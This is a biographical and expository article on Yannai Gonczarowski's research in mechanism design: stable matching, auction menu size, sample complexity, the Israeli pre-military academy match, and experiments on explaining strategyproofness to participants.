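# Yannai Gonczarowski: career and research, from mechanism design to LLM agents in markets

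## Career, honours and the field he works in

Yannai A. Gonczarowski is an economic theorist and computer scientist at Harvard University. He works mostly on mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for auctions, school admissions and similar markets when participants act in their own interest. According to his Harvard biography page, *Yannai A. Gonczarowski*, he is the first member of Harvard's faculty to hold appointments in both economics and computer science. He has also turned to experiments in which large language models set prices and bid, beginning with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024). He is a professionally trained opera singer as well.

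### Education and posts

Gonczarowski earned his three scientific degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He finished his B.Sc., in mathematics and computer science, as class valedictorian, according to the profile *Yannai A. Gonczarowski* by the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which supported his doctorate with an Adams Fellowship. His M.Sc. was in mathematics, and his two advisers were Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, and Yoram Moses, an electrical engineer at the Technion in Haifa. He and Moses wrote about how separate computers coordinate and what information each can have about the others. He has continued to work on the subject, and the bibliography dblp, under *Yannai A. Gonczarowski*, lists joint papers with Moses from 2013 and another, on common knowledge, from 2024.

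He returned to game theory for his doctorate, under the mathematician Sergiu Hart and the computer scientist Noam Nisan. His thesis, *Aspects of Complexity and Simplicity in Economic Mechanisms*, is about how complicated a good auction or matching procedure has to be. It is dated 2018, though the Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists his graduation year as 2019.

Through most of those years he was also a long-term research intern at Microsoft Research in Herzliya, where Moshe Babaioff mentored him. He also worked as a software engineer at Google, for six years according to *SEAS Hires Seven New Computer Science Professors* (Kahn, 2021), an article in Harvard's student newspaper. According to his own short profile, *Yannai Gonczarowski*, he decided to go into academia full-time midway through the doctorate.

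He then held a brief fellowship at Tel Aviv University, hosted by Michal Feldman and Amos Fiat. He moved to Microsoft Research New England as a postdoc in the summer of 2019 and joined Harvard as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2021. He spent the 2025–26 academic year on leave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, split between its computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and the Sloan School of Management. He appears to have returned to Harvard by the autumn of 2026, still as an assistant professor, since Harvard's faculty list shows no leave beyond that year and the 20 August 2026 version of the collusion paper lists both Harvard departments as his affiliation.

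### Honours and the textbook

Gonczarowski's doctoral thesis won the 2018 Michael B. Maschler Prize, which the Israeli chapter of the Game Theory Society awards each year to an outstanding research student in Israel, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's notice *Yannai Gonczarowski awarded the Michael B. Maschler Prize* (2018). It also won the 2018 dissertation award of ACM SIGecom, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on economics and computation. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Yannai A. Gonczarowski wins the 2019 SIGecom Disseration Award* (2019) has the later year in its title because the news came out only in May 2019.

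SIGecom also named him the first winner of its award for the best presentation by a student or postdoctoral researcher, for a talk at EC'18, the group's 2018 annual conference. In 2019 he won the best paper award at MATCH-UP, a workshop on matching. The blog post *Congratulations to Yannai Gonczarowski* (2019) reports that award without naming the paper. It was probably for his work with Lior Kovalio, Nisan and Assaf Romm on assigning young Israelis to gap-year programmes, since the post also links to his talk on it. That work won him first place in the 2020 Michael H. Rothkopf Junior Researcher Paper Prize from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

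In the same blog post, Romm writes that Gonczarowski belongs to a growing group of "CS people who are also 'real' market designers". Romm is a co-author and hardly neutral, but the prizes support this description, since computer scientists honoured the thesis and operations researchers honoured a system that people use.

He also wrote a textbook with Nisan, *Mathematical Logic through Python*, which Cambridge University Press published. It covers a first course in logic for computer science students and relies on their intuitions from programming. As a doctoral student, Gonczarowski lectured in a compulsory introductory course, and the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities reports that he ranked first that year among all the university's lecturers and teaching assistants in computer science and engineering.

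### Computer-science-inspired economics

In *Economics and Computation*, a Harvard course page, Procaccia describes two kinds of exchange between the disciplines: computational thinking is applied to economic theory, and economic approaches to problems in computer science and artificial intelligence. Gonczarowski's work is of the first kind. He calls it computer-science-inspired economics and defines it on his homepage as using "approaches, aesthetics, and techniques traditionally originating in computer science" to reach insights that matter to economists. He teaches a doctoral course on it, which both departments list.

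Suppose, for example, that 1,000 applicants must be matched with 1,000 places, and each side ranks everyone on the other. An economist will ask whether a satisfactory assignment exists and whether people have reason to rank honestly. A computer scientist will ask how many of the two million entries in those lists are needed to find such an assignment. A clever series of short questions might find one using only a small fraction of them. A proof that no series of questions can do so would be useful to economists too, because it would mean that the goal itself requires collecting a large share of the information, however the forms are designed.

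Communication is one such resource. Gonczarowski has also studied data, asking how many past bids a seller must see to choose good auction rules, and description, asking how long a list of options and prices a seller needs to earn close to the maximum. Computer scientists often answer such questions for the most difficult preferences anyone could construct, and those in real markets may be less difficult.

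### Mechanisms, menus and honest reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report into an outcome, such as who gets an item and at what price. For example, in one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If your two rivals bid 40 and 55 for a painting, then whatever you bid, you will either get the painting for 55 or get nothing and pay nothing. These two outcomes are your menu, the set of outcomes (with any prices) from which your report in effect picks one. The menu depends on your rivals' bids but not on yours.

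In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, you do best by bidding what the painting is worth to you. If the highest rival bid is 55 and you value the painting at 70, bidding 70 wins it and leaves you 15 ahead. If you value it at 50, bidding 50 loses, which is better than paying 55. A mechanism like this is strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. An auction where the winner pays their own bid is not strategyproof. If you value the painting at 70, bidding 70 gains you nothing, while bidding 56 gains you 14.

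Many markets have no prices to adjust. Medical interns and hospitals, or students and colleges, need a matching, which assigns people on one side to positions on the other. A matching is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Stability matters in practice because two parties who prefer each other have a reason to ignore the official result and make their own arrangement. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure that finds one, now known as deferred acceptance.

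### Deferred acceptance by hand

Let A, B and C be applicants, and let X, Y and Z be programmes with one place each. Each programme's director ranks the applicants.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | X | Y | Z |
| Applicant B | Y | X | Z |
| Applicant C | X | Y | Z |
| Director of X | B | A | C |
| Director of Y | A | B | C |
| Director of Z | A | B | C |

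In each round, every rejected applicant applies to their favourite programme among those that have not yet turned them away. Each director provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Acceptance is "deferred" because a better applicant may still apply in a later round.

1. A and C apply to X, and B applies to Y. The director of X holds A and rejects C. The director of Y holds B.
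2. C applies to Y. The director there prefers B and rejects C.
3. C applies to Z. No director rejects anyone, so the procedure stops.

The result is A at X, B at Y and C at Z. This matching is stable because A and B have their first choices, and although C would prefer X or Y, the directors there prefer the applicants they already have.

C could not have done better with a different list. Given what everyone else reports, X and Y reject C whatever C writes, so C's menu contains only Z. A's menu contains all three programmes, and A gets the best of them by listing honestly. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that, in general, no applicant can gain by lying, and no group of applicants can lie together in a way that benefits every member.

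Directors, however, can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the director of X falsely ranks C above A, making her list B, C, A. In the first round she keeps C and rejects A. A then goes to Y, whose director prefers A and rejects B. B goes to X, whose director takes B and rejects C. C tries Y, is rejected, and ends at Z. The director of X now has B, her true first choice, because she rejected an applicant she actually liked. So when applicants propose, deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the applicants but not for the directors.

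### Where the research began

The director of Y did not lie in that example, yet she gained by swapping B for A, her first choice, while applicants A and B both lost. This pattern follows from Gonczarowski's earliest theorem. The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities reports that he stated and proved a new game theory result during an introductory discrete mathematics course, in the first semester of his B.Sc., and later published it in a journal. That result is almost certainly the one in *On Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm*, by Gonczarowski and Friedgut (2011). The paper grew out of his undergraduate thesis, appeared in a journal in 2013, and remained his only journal article for several years.

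Gonczarowski and Friedgut describe the procedure as a courtship in which men (the applicants) serenade women (the directors), and each round is a "night". They prove that if any group of directors submits false rankings while everyone else is honest, and none of the liars ends up worse off than under honest reports, then no director ends up worse off and no applicant ends up better off. The "sisterhood" of the title is this harmony between the lying and the honest directors.

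The proof is short and works by contradiction. It compares an honest run of the procedure with a run that includes lies, under the assumption that the lies leave some applicant better off.

1. This applicant now has a programme that he prefers to his honest-run result. In the honest run he must have tried it first, so its director rejected him there.
2. That director has therefore ended up, after the lies, with someone she turned away in the honest run. She is worse off. Since no liar is worse off, she is not a liar.
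3. On the night she rejected him, she kept a rival whom she likes more. In the run with lies this rival never came to her, or she would have kept him again. He must have found a programme that he prefers to hers.
4. In the honest run the rival would have tried that other programme before coming to her, so its director had already rejected him, on an earlier night.
5. The second director is now in exactly the position of the first, and the argument repeats. Each rejection requires another on a strictly earlier night, which is impossible in a procedure that has a first night.

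So no applicant gains, and it follows that no director is worse off. A director who was worse off would have to be honest, and the applicant she lost would never have applied to her in the run with lies. He would therefore have found something better, which the proof has ruled out.

Experts knew part of this already. Alvin Roth, the economist who had shown that American hospitals were recruiting interns by a similar procedure from 1951, sent a sketch of a proof in December 2007. Gonczarowski and Friedgut point out that it covers only the case in which each liar tells the lie that is best for her, given what the others report, and members of a group need not do that. In their example, with four on each side, no director can gain by lying alone, but two can gain together if one of them settles for her second choice. If she takes her first choice instead, her partner ends up worse off and goes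 back to telling the truth, which leaves both with what they had at the start. The new proof also covers the matching that the pair reaches, while the older arguments do not, because that matching is not stable.

The theorem also holds in more realistic settings, where programmes have several places and either side may declare some partners unacceptable. In these settings, such lies can change which partners someone gets, but not how many. In the basic one-to-one case, if only one director lies and she gains, at least one honest director gains too.

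The paper leaves open how much this matters in real markets. Its examples had to be constructed carefully, with preferences that differ sharply from person to person, whereas most students probably rank colleges in a broadly similar order. The liars in these examples also know everyone's preferences. Gonczarowski and Friedgut suggest studying whether people with only a statistical idea of what others want could expect to gain by lying.

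## Theorems on auctions and matching

### How long a menu must be

A seller has two items and one buyer. The buyer values each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently, and values the pair at the sum. The seller knows these odds but not the actual values. She can charge 1 for an item and always sell it, or charge 2 and sell it half the time. Either way she earns 1 on average, so selling the two items separately earns her 2. If she instead offers only the pair, at a price of 3, the buyer refuses only when both values are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so she earns 2.25 on average.

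Hart and Nisan, Gonczarowski's doctoral advisers, give this example in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012), along with others in which bundling does worse. If each item's value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, selling separately earns 1 on average and bundling earns only 0.75. If each value is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, the best menu offers either item for 2 or both for 3. Sometimes the best menu includes a lottery. When the values are 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, it offers a 50% chance of getting either item for 1, or both items with certainty for 4.

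Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that one fixed price is best for selling a single item. With two or more items, the best auction can require a menu, where each entry gives a probability of receiving each item and one price for the whole combination. The best menu can be infinitely long, because it may include a continuous range of probabilities and prices. Hart and Nisan proposed measuring an auction's complexity by its menu size, the number of entries apart from "buy nothing".

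Menu size can make simple pricing look complex. A shop with 20 separately priced items has a short price list but a menu of over a million entries, one for each set of items a customer could buy. Hart and Nisan themselves call the measure "very crude" in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013). It does have a concrete meaning, though, because the base-2 logarithm of the menu size is the number of bits (yes/no answers) the buyer must send to communicate her choice. A menu of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits.

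In *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer*, Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) showed that the better of two simple menus, selling items separately or as a bundle, always earns at least one sixth of the best possible revenue. Hart and Nisan asked whether finite menus could get as close to the maximum as the seller likes.

Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, proved that for any number of items n and any loss ε, some finite menu size is enough to earn a share 1 − ε of the best revenue, whatever the distributions of the buyer's values. This size is at most (n/ε)^(cn), where c is a constant. The theorem applies to a single buyer whose values are additive and independent across items. If the values are correlated, no finite menu size guarantees any fixed share of the best revenue.

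The proof is difficult because the values need no upper limit. With a limit, the seller could round all probabilities and prices to a grid. Rounding might lead a buyer to switch from an expensive entry to a cheap one, but a small percentage discount on everything prevents this because it saves the buyer more on expensive entries. Without a limit, a slightly lower probability of getting an extremely valuable item could change the buyer's choice completely, so the proof treats expensive entries separately.

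1. Set a high threshold. Because the values are independent, two items rarely exceed it together, and the seller loses little by ignoring the cases in which they do.
2. A buyer who picks a very expensive entry now wants it mainly for one item. Replace each such entry with entries that offer one item each, at a slight discount.
3. The expensive part of the menu now resembles a set of single-item sales. Myerson's analysis cuts it to at most two entries per item.
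4. Discount the cheap entries and round them to a grid.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of items, n, and a seller who wants to lose no more than a fraction 1/n of the maximum revenue does need exponentially many menu entries. A menu whose size is polynomial in n (it grows like a fixed power of n) is enough to come close to the revenue from selling the items separately, and hence to earn a constant fraction of the maximum. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan left open whether polynomial-size menus can also achieve a fixed small loss, such as 1%. They report having opposing conjectures.

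### Straight lines against a curve

Gonczarowski then fixed the number of items at two and asked how quickly the menu must grow as the seller accepts smaller losses. The buyer's values lie between 0 and 1, and the loss, ε, is now an amount of money instead of a percentage. Hart and Nisan had shown that a constant times 1/ε⁴ entries is enough, but nobody had a lower bound on the growth. In *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017), Gonczarowski proved that for some distributions the seller needs at least a constant times the fourth root of 1/ε entries. His example is a quite ordinary distribution in which the two values are independent and each has density 2(1 − x), so low values are more likely than high ones.

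The proof builds on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Christos Tzamos, who paired the seller's problem with the problem of transporting mass from some points to others at the lowest cost. Every valid transport plan gives an upper bound on revenue, and the bound from the best plan equals the maximum revenue. A menu achieves this maximum only if the buyer's gain from it changes in a prescribed way along every route in that plan.

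The possible pairs of values can be represented as points in a square. In part of the square, the best menu gives nothing to buyers below a certain curve and gives item 2 with certainty to buyers above it. A menu with C entries can approximate this curve with at most C straight segments. Over at least half the curve's width, the segments are off by a distance of order 1/C² or more. The lost revenue is at least on the order of that distance squared, or 1/C⁴. To keep the loss below ε, C must therefore be at least on the order of the fourth root of 1/ε.

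The bounds are far apart. For a loss of 1/10,000, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 10 entries and Hart and Nisan's upper bound is 10¹⁶. Gonczarowski reduces the upper bound to 10⁸ under an assumption about distributions that is standard in economics. The number of bits needed, however, is known up to a constant factor, because the logarithm of any fixed power of 1/ε is a constant multiple of log(1/ε). The same holds for any fixed number of items greater than one, while a single item needs only one bit.

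Later work has looked for measures other than menu size. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) gives cases in which the best auction needs an enormous menu, but the buyer and seller can run it efficiently if their communication may be randomized. *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited* (2022) counts how many questions about her own values a buyer must answer to find her best option, which is closer to the effort of shopping. Menu size is also still used. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (2026) applies it to buyers with private budgets and shows that the lost revenue can grow without limit if the menu grows too slowly as the possible values and budgets rise.

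### How much past data a seller needs

All these results assume that the seller knows the distribution of the buyer's values, but a real seller is more likely to have records of past buyers. In *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018), Gonczarowski and S. Matthew Weinberg, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked how many such records the seller needs.

In their setting, n bidders have values for m items, all independent and between 0 and a known maximum H. They consider auctions in which no bidder can gain more than a small amount η on average by lying if the others are honest, a weaker condition than strategyproofness. They prove that a polynomial number of samples from each distribution is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an auction of this kind whose expected revenue is within ε of the best such auction. The polynomial is in n, m,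 H, 1/ε, 1/η and log(1/δ). A bidder's value for several items need not be the sum of the item values, as long as a small change in one item's value has only a small effect on how much the bidder values any outcome.

The seller rounds the samples down to a grid, finds the auction that would earn most if the rounded samples were the true distribution, and applies it to rounded bids. An auction tailored to past buyers may overfit and do badly with new ones. Earlier researchers avoided this by restricting the seller to a simple family of auctions, but nobody knew of one that always contains a nearly optimal auction for several items.

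Gonczarowski and Weinberg instead count the auctions that the procedure could ever produce. Suppose there is one bidder and two items, with values below 10 that the seller rounds down to whole numbers, so each item has ten possible values. With S samples per item, each value can appear between 0 and S times, so the data can take at most (S + 1)²⁰ forms, and each form leads to one auction. For 999 samples this is 10⁶⁰ auctions, and for 9,999 it is 10⁸⁰. The chance that the samples badly misrepresent the revenue of any particular auction falls exponentially with S. Going from 999 to 9,999 samples raises the exponent in the count by only a third, but multiplies the exponent in the bound on that chance by about ten. With enough samples, the data are therefore likely to be reliable for all the candidates at once. The optimal auction may not be among them, but it does not depend on the samples,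 so the proof can add it to the list.

This sample count depends on the items' values being independent, which lets the seller treat each item's data separately. Shaddin Dughmi, Li Han and Nisan had already shown that when values are correlated, a seller can need exponentially many samples even with one buyer.

The theorem does not give an efficient way to compute the auction. The procedure requires the seller to find a nearly optimal auction for a known distribution, and Gonczarowski and Weinberg had no efficient way to do this for several items. Hart and Nisan report that the exact version of the problem is computationally intractable. Computing time, rather than data, may therefore be the main obstacle. An efficient method for known distributions would make the whole procedure efficient, as Myerson's work already does for a single item. With one bidder or one item, the auction can also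 be exactly truthful. With several of each, the known way to remove the allowance η takes a number of samples exponential in the number of items. Whether a polynomial number would be enough is the paper's main open problem.

### Why a stable matching takes so many questions

In 1976, the computer scientist Donald Knuth raised a version of the question of whether one can find a stable matching by asking participants short questions, without collecting most of their rankings. With n participants on each side, deferred acceptance takes on the order of n² steps in the worst case but only about n log n on average when preferences are random, which gave some hope for a faster method.

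*A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014), by Gonczarowski, Noam Nisan, Rafail Ostrovsky and Will Rosenbaum, proves that any method for finding a stable matching between two sides of n participants each needs at least a constant times n² yes/no questions in the worst case. With 1,000 participants on each side, that is on the order of a million questions. The bound holds for questions of any kind, provided that each concerns only one side's preferences. Ilya Segal had already proved a bound of this order, but not for randomized methods, which the 2014 result also covers.

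The proof uses a standard problem called disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a long list of yes/no entries and want to know whether both lists have "yes" at any of the same positions. Other researchers had proved that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists, even if they accept a moderate chance of error.

In the reduction, Alice knows all the applicants' preferences and Bob knows all the directors'. The matching to be checked puts applicant 1 at programme 1, applicant 2 at programme 2, and so on. Alice and Bob each have a list with a "yes" or "no" for every other combination of applicant and programme. The applicant prefers that programme to their own exactly when Alice's entry is "yes", and the director prefers that applicant to their own exactly when Bob's entry is "yes". The matching is therefore unstable exactly when both lists have "yes"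 in the same position. Checking the stability of n pairs thus solves a disjointness problem with n(n − 1) positions, so it must take about as much communication. Finding a stable matching requires a more elaborate version of this construction.

The bound still holds for an approximate method that only has to find a matching that shares more than half of its pairs with some stable matching. A matching can also be nearly stable in the sense that few applicants and directors would rather have each other. Gonczarowski and colleagues give an example in which this is true of only one applicant and one director, although the matching shares no pair with the only stable matching. They do not know whether a matching that is nearly stable in this second sense would be easier to find.

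The bound matters in practice because people often have to work out their preferences, for instance by going to interviews. Markets where people have similar or predictable tastes may need far fewer questions.

### Strategyproof, but not obviously

Participants also need to believe that honesty is safe. Ordinary strategyproofness compares honesty and lying while holding everyone else's reports fixed. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for people who cannot reason through those cases one by one. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant has to act, the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good as the best result that could follow from lying.

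In the sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding 70 for the painting you value at 70 might get you nothing, while bidding 60 might win it for 5. Bidding honestly is still best, but to see this you have to compare the two bids against the same rival bids. You don't need that comparison in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains. While the price is below 70, you gain nothing by dropping out and can't lose money by staying in until 70. Above 70, you can only lose by staying. The rising auction is therefore obviously strategyproof and the sealed-bid auction is not, although honest bidders get the same result from both.

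In *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (2015), Gonczarowski and Itai Ashlagi, who works on market design at Stanford, asked whether some step-by-step version of deferred acceptance is obviously strategyproof for the applicants. They proved that with at least three participants on each side, the directors can have rankings for which no stable mechanism has this property.

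The proof needs only three applicants and three programmes. The director of X ranks the applicants A, B, C, the director of Y ranks them B, C, A, and the director of Z ranks them C, A, B. The proof needs to consider only two possible lists for each applicant.

| | One possible list | The other possible list |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | Z, Y, X | Y, X, Z |
| Applicant B | X, Z, Y | Z, Y, X |
| Applicant C | Y, X, Z | X, Z, Y |

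In any mechanism, some applicant must be the first to report which list is theirs, before anything is known about the others' lists. The example is symmetric, so suppose this applicant is A, whose true list is Y, X, Z. If A is honest, B may have the list Z, Y, X and C the list Y, X, Z, in which case C takes Y and A ends up at X. If A lies, B and C may both have the list X, Z, Y, in which case A ends up at Y, his first choice. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying, so the mechanism fails Li's test.

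The lie gains A nothing, because he would also have got Y by being honest if B and C had submitted the same lists. But seeing this takes the kind of reasoning that participants should not need under Li's standard. No other stable mechanism avoids the problem, because applicant-proposing deferred acceptance gives the only stable outcomes that are strategyproof for applicants even in the ordinary sense.

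A larger market has the same problem if any three applicants and three programmes in it form this pattern. When directors' rankings are random, this becomes almost certain as the market grows. The theorem assumes that applicants may have any preferences. It does not apply if the directors' rankings are similar enough. For example, if all the directors rank the applicants in the same order, the organisers can call the applicants in that order and let each choose from the remaining places, which is obviously strategyproof.

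Ashlagi and Gonczarowski left open exactly how much directors may disagree. Clayton Thomas (2020) found in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* that they may disagree very little. Either directors disagree about only two applicants at a time, or all but two of them must rank the applicants concerned identically. Thomas had hoped to find interesting new cases and was surprised that there were none. He concludes that the field needs new definitions of simplicity for mechanisms that are practical and still easy to explain.

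Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggest that better explanations may not prevent the mistakes applicants make under deferred acceptance, and that organisers therefore need to earn applicants' trust. Their theorem covers every stable mechanism, including ones not yet invented, which no experiment could do. But the suggestion about explanations also depends on the empirical question of whether Li's definition captures what people find difficult. The evidence that applicants misreport comes from experiments, surveys and field data. A proof cannot establish how many applicants will misreport, or whether a different description of the same mechanism would change their minds.

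## A matching system in use and experiments with people

### Exploding offers

Most Israelis finish high school at about 18 and must then enlist in the army. Some first spend a year at a *mechina* (plural *mechinot*), a pre-military academy where they study and volunteer. More than 50 of these academies operate independently. Some are religious, some secular and some mixed, and their politics differ widely. Gonczarowski designed a national match for the academies with Lior Kovalio, Noam Nisan and Assaf Romm. *Matching for the Israeli "Mechinot" Gap-Year Programs* (Gonczarowski, Kovalio and colleagues, 2019) describes it.

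Under the old system, candidates visited programmes between October and January, usually for a weekend, and staff admitted people as they went along. Staff were building a group of roughly 25 to 100 for each programme and cared about its mix, so they needed to know who was coming before deciding whom to admit next. So they made "exploding" offers, which a candidate often had to accept within days or lose. Some candidates received one from the first programme they visited, before seeing any others. Candidates and staff asked for more time, timed their decisions strategically and changed their minds afterwards.

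In 2017 the four researchers proposed a central match to the programmes' joint council, which was glad to try it. The first match left out the religious programmes and a few small ones. Visits went on as before, but staff made no offers. In January each candidate ranked the programmes they had visited, and each programme's staff filled in a spreadsheet about the candidates.

### Why standard deferred acceptance was not enough

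The staff ranked candidates individually, but many also wanted a group that reflected Israeli society. The spreadsheet let them define whatever populations they cared about, such as women, religious people, members of a minority or people from one town. For each population they could set a maximum quota, which the algorithm never exceeds, and a minimum target, which it tries to meet. The algorithm then chooses among a programme's applicants in two passes:

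1. It goes down the ranking and takes anyone who belongs to a population still short of its target, unless this would break a quota.
2. It goes down the ranking again and fills the remaining places, still within the quotas.

A candidate who helps meet three targets gets no more priority than one who helps meet a single target. The designers wanted to stop a few people from using up many of the places meant for under-represented groups.

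Deferred acceptance normally works because rejections never need to be reconsidered, since new applicants can only make a place harder to get. Quotas and targets can break this rule. Suppose a programme with several free places ranks Chen first, Dan second and Eli third. All three are from the north, and the staff want at least one northerner. Dan and Eli went to the same school, and the staff will take at most one person from it. Only Eli is religious, and the staff want at least one religious person.

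Dan and Eli apply first. The algorithm takes Dan, who meets the northern target, and the school quota then excludes Eli. In a later round, Chen applies after being rejected elsewhere. Chen now meets the northern target, so Dan loses his special priority, while Eli would still meet the religious target. If the staff were choosing among all three, they would take Chen and Eli, but the algorithm has already rejected Eli. If Eli prefers this programme to wherever he ends up, the matching is unstable.

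Gonczarowski and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that a stable matching may not exist and that candidates can gain by misreporting. They also prove that both problems disappear if any two populations that a programme defines are either separate or nested, and populations with targets do not overlap. Real programmes did not meet these conditions because, for example, they set quotas and targets for both region and religion.

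### The changed algorithm

The team ran deferred acceptance anyway, with candidates proposing and the two passes making each programme's choices, because trial runs had produced few unstable pairs. They then added a repair stage, which moves a candidate to a programme they prefer if it can take them without dropping anyone, and repeats until no such moves remain. The repairs must end because each move helps one candidate and harms no other.

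The researchers could not promise strategyproofness, so they asked candidates and parents what kinds of misreporting they were considering. Some candidates feared that if they listed extra programmes, they might get one of those instead of a better one. Others had an assured place and feared losing it unless they ranked it first. The researchers proved that under deferred acceptance, whatever the populations, cutting programmes off the end of a list never helps, and a candidate who lists an assured place anywhere will get it or something they ranked higher. The repair stage preserves the second guarantee but can break the first in contrived cases. The team kept the repair stage because they thought no candidate would know enough to exploit those cases.

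### Three years of matches

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| Places | 1,760 | 2,067 | 2,329 |
| Candidates who submitted rankings | 2,580 | 2,842 | 3,117 |
| Candidates matched | 1,607 | 1,801 | 1,937 |
| Share of matched candidates who got their first choice | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Remaining unstable pairs | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The share who got their first choice counts only candidates who got a place. Of all the candidates who submitted rankings in 2018, a little over half got their first choice. The share of places that the match filled fell from 91% in 2018 to 83% in 2020, though programmes quickly filled many of the remaining places after the 2018 match.

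The unstable pairs were few and minor. All nine in 2018 involved one programme, which had admitted 19 of the 20 candidates it wanted from a certain kind of area. Admitting any one of the nine candidates would have resolved the other eight pairs. The researchers also ran the same rankings through the Boston mechanism, in which each round's acceptances are final. It produced 147 unstable pairs and did not match any more candidates. This comparison is rough, because candidates would probably have ranked programmes differently under the Boston rules.

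In a survey after the first match, 92% of candidates said they had ranked honestly, but 10% of those left without a place said their first-choice programme had promised them one. Staff had often told candidates that they were ranked "first" when many people shared that rank, or when a quota could still keep them out. From 2019, staff could mark a candidate as certain to get in, even if this broke a quota. The programmes also agreed to begin any message about rankings with one of three standard texts.

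The designers added a second repair in 2019. It lets a programme replace a matched candidate with an unmatched one whom the staff prefer, provided the person replaced has no other option. In 2020 the two repairs together cut the number of unstable pairs from 53 to 5. But the second repair does this partly by leaving some candidates worse off, and it can reward candidates for listing more programmes.

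These results show that staff can express complicated diversity goals in a form an algorithm can use, and that the theoretical problems were rare in this market. The match is stable relative to what staff wrote in their spreadsheets, which may not be quite what they wanted. But programmes did not try to bypass the match, and some that had stayed out later joined. Candidates are probably better off than they were with exploding offers, but the paper has no comparable figures from before 2018 to show by how much. One market also cannot show how well the algorithm would work elsewhere, especially since the designers kept adjusting it to the cases they saw and met some programmes' staff in person to help with the spreadsheets.

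### Describing a mechanism by its menu

Before ranking, candidates watched a video explaining why the two kinds of misreporting would not help them. Gonczarowski has since studied how to give such explanations. In 2024 Gonczarowski and Scott Kominers organised a workshop at Stony Brook on communicating clearly to market participants.

The usual description of deferred acceptance follows the proposals and rejections round by round. You can follow every step and still not see why honesty is safe, because your own list affects what happens along the way. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (2022), Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas propose describing the mechanism to each participant in two steps. The first uses only other people's reports to work out your menu, and the second gives you your favourite item on it. Your report cannot change the menu, so you can only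 lose by misreporting your favourite. For deferred acceptance with one place per programme, the description goes roughly like this:

1. Leave yourself out. The programmes make offers to all the other applicants, starting with the ones they like best. Each applicant keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest, until there are no more offers to make.
2. Your menu contains every programme that either has no one or prefers you to the person it has. You get whichever of these is highest on your list.

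In the earlier example with three applicants and three programmes, if applicant C is left out, the programmes' offers put A at Y and B at X, and Z has no one. The directors of X and Y each prefer the applicant they have over C, so C's menu contains only Z, as before.

The menu shows C where C will go and why no other list would have helped, but it doesn't reliably show where anyone else will go. In C's calculation, A went to Y and B went to X, whereas the official result puts A at X and B at Y. Each applicant also needs a separate calculation, which makes it hard to see that the results never give two people the same place.

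In this description the programmes make the offers, although in the official procedure the applicants do. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas prove that any menu description of deferred acceptance must differ substantially from the traditional description. This is not true of other common matching mechanisms, such as top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. In *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski and Thomas (2022) found that top trading cycles is more complex than deferred acceptance in how one applicant can affect another's menu and in how organisers can announce the results. The two mechanisms are about equally complex in how one applicant can affect the whole matching and in how participants can check it.

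### Does understanding the procedure help?

In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Guy Ishai and Thomas tested these ideas on 542 people recruited through the online platform Prolific and at Cornell University. They divided participants among five treatments. Two taught the procedure, one in the traditional form and the other as a menu description. Two more explained only that the mechanism is strategyproof, one in terms of menus and the other with a textbook-style definition. The fifth gave neither kind of explanation.

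The researchers separately measured whether people could work out the procedure's results, whether they understood strategyproofness (that ranking honestly could not hurt them), and whether they ranked honestly when money was at stake. Many learned to calculate the results correctly with the help of an interactive display, but this did not mean they understood strategyproofness. The menu explanation conveyed it significantly better than any other treatment.

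Average effects on behaviour were small, but people who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test of strategyproofness ranked honestly at very high rates. Perhaps partial understanding does little, and the better explanation brought too few additional people up to that level to change the average much. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers randomized only the explanations. People who do well on such a test may also be more attentive, or more willing to trust what they are told.

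In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner report a more encouraging result from a separate experiment. They gave participants a similar description of top trading cycles, and honest reporting increased, especially among people who were good with numbers. A clear explanation may therefore help least the people who most need it.

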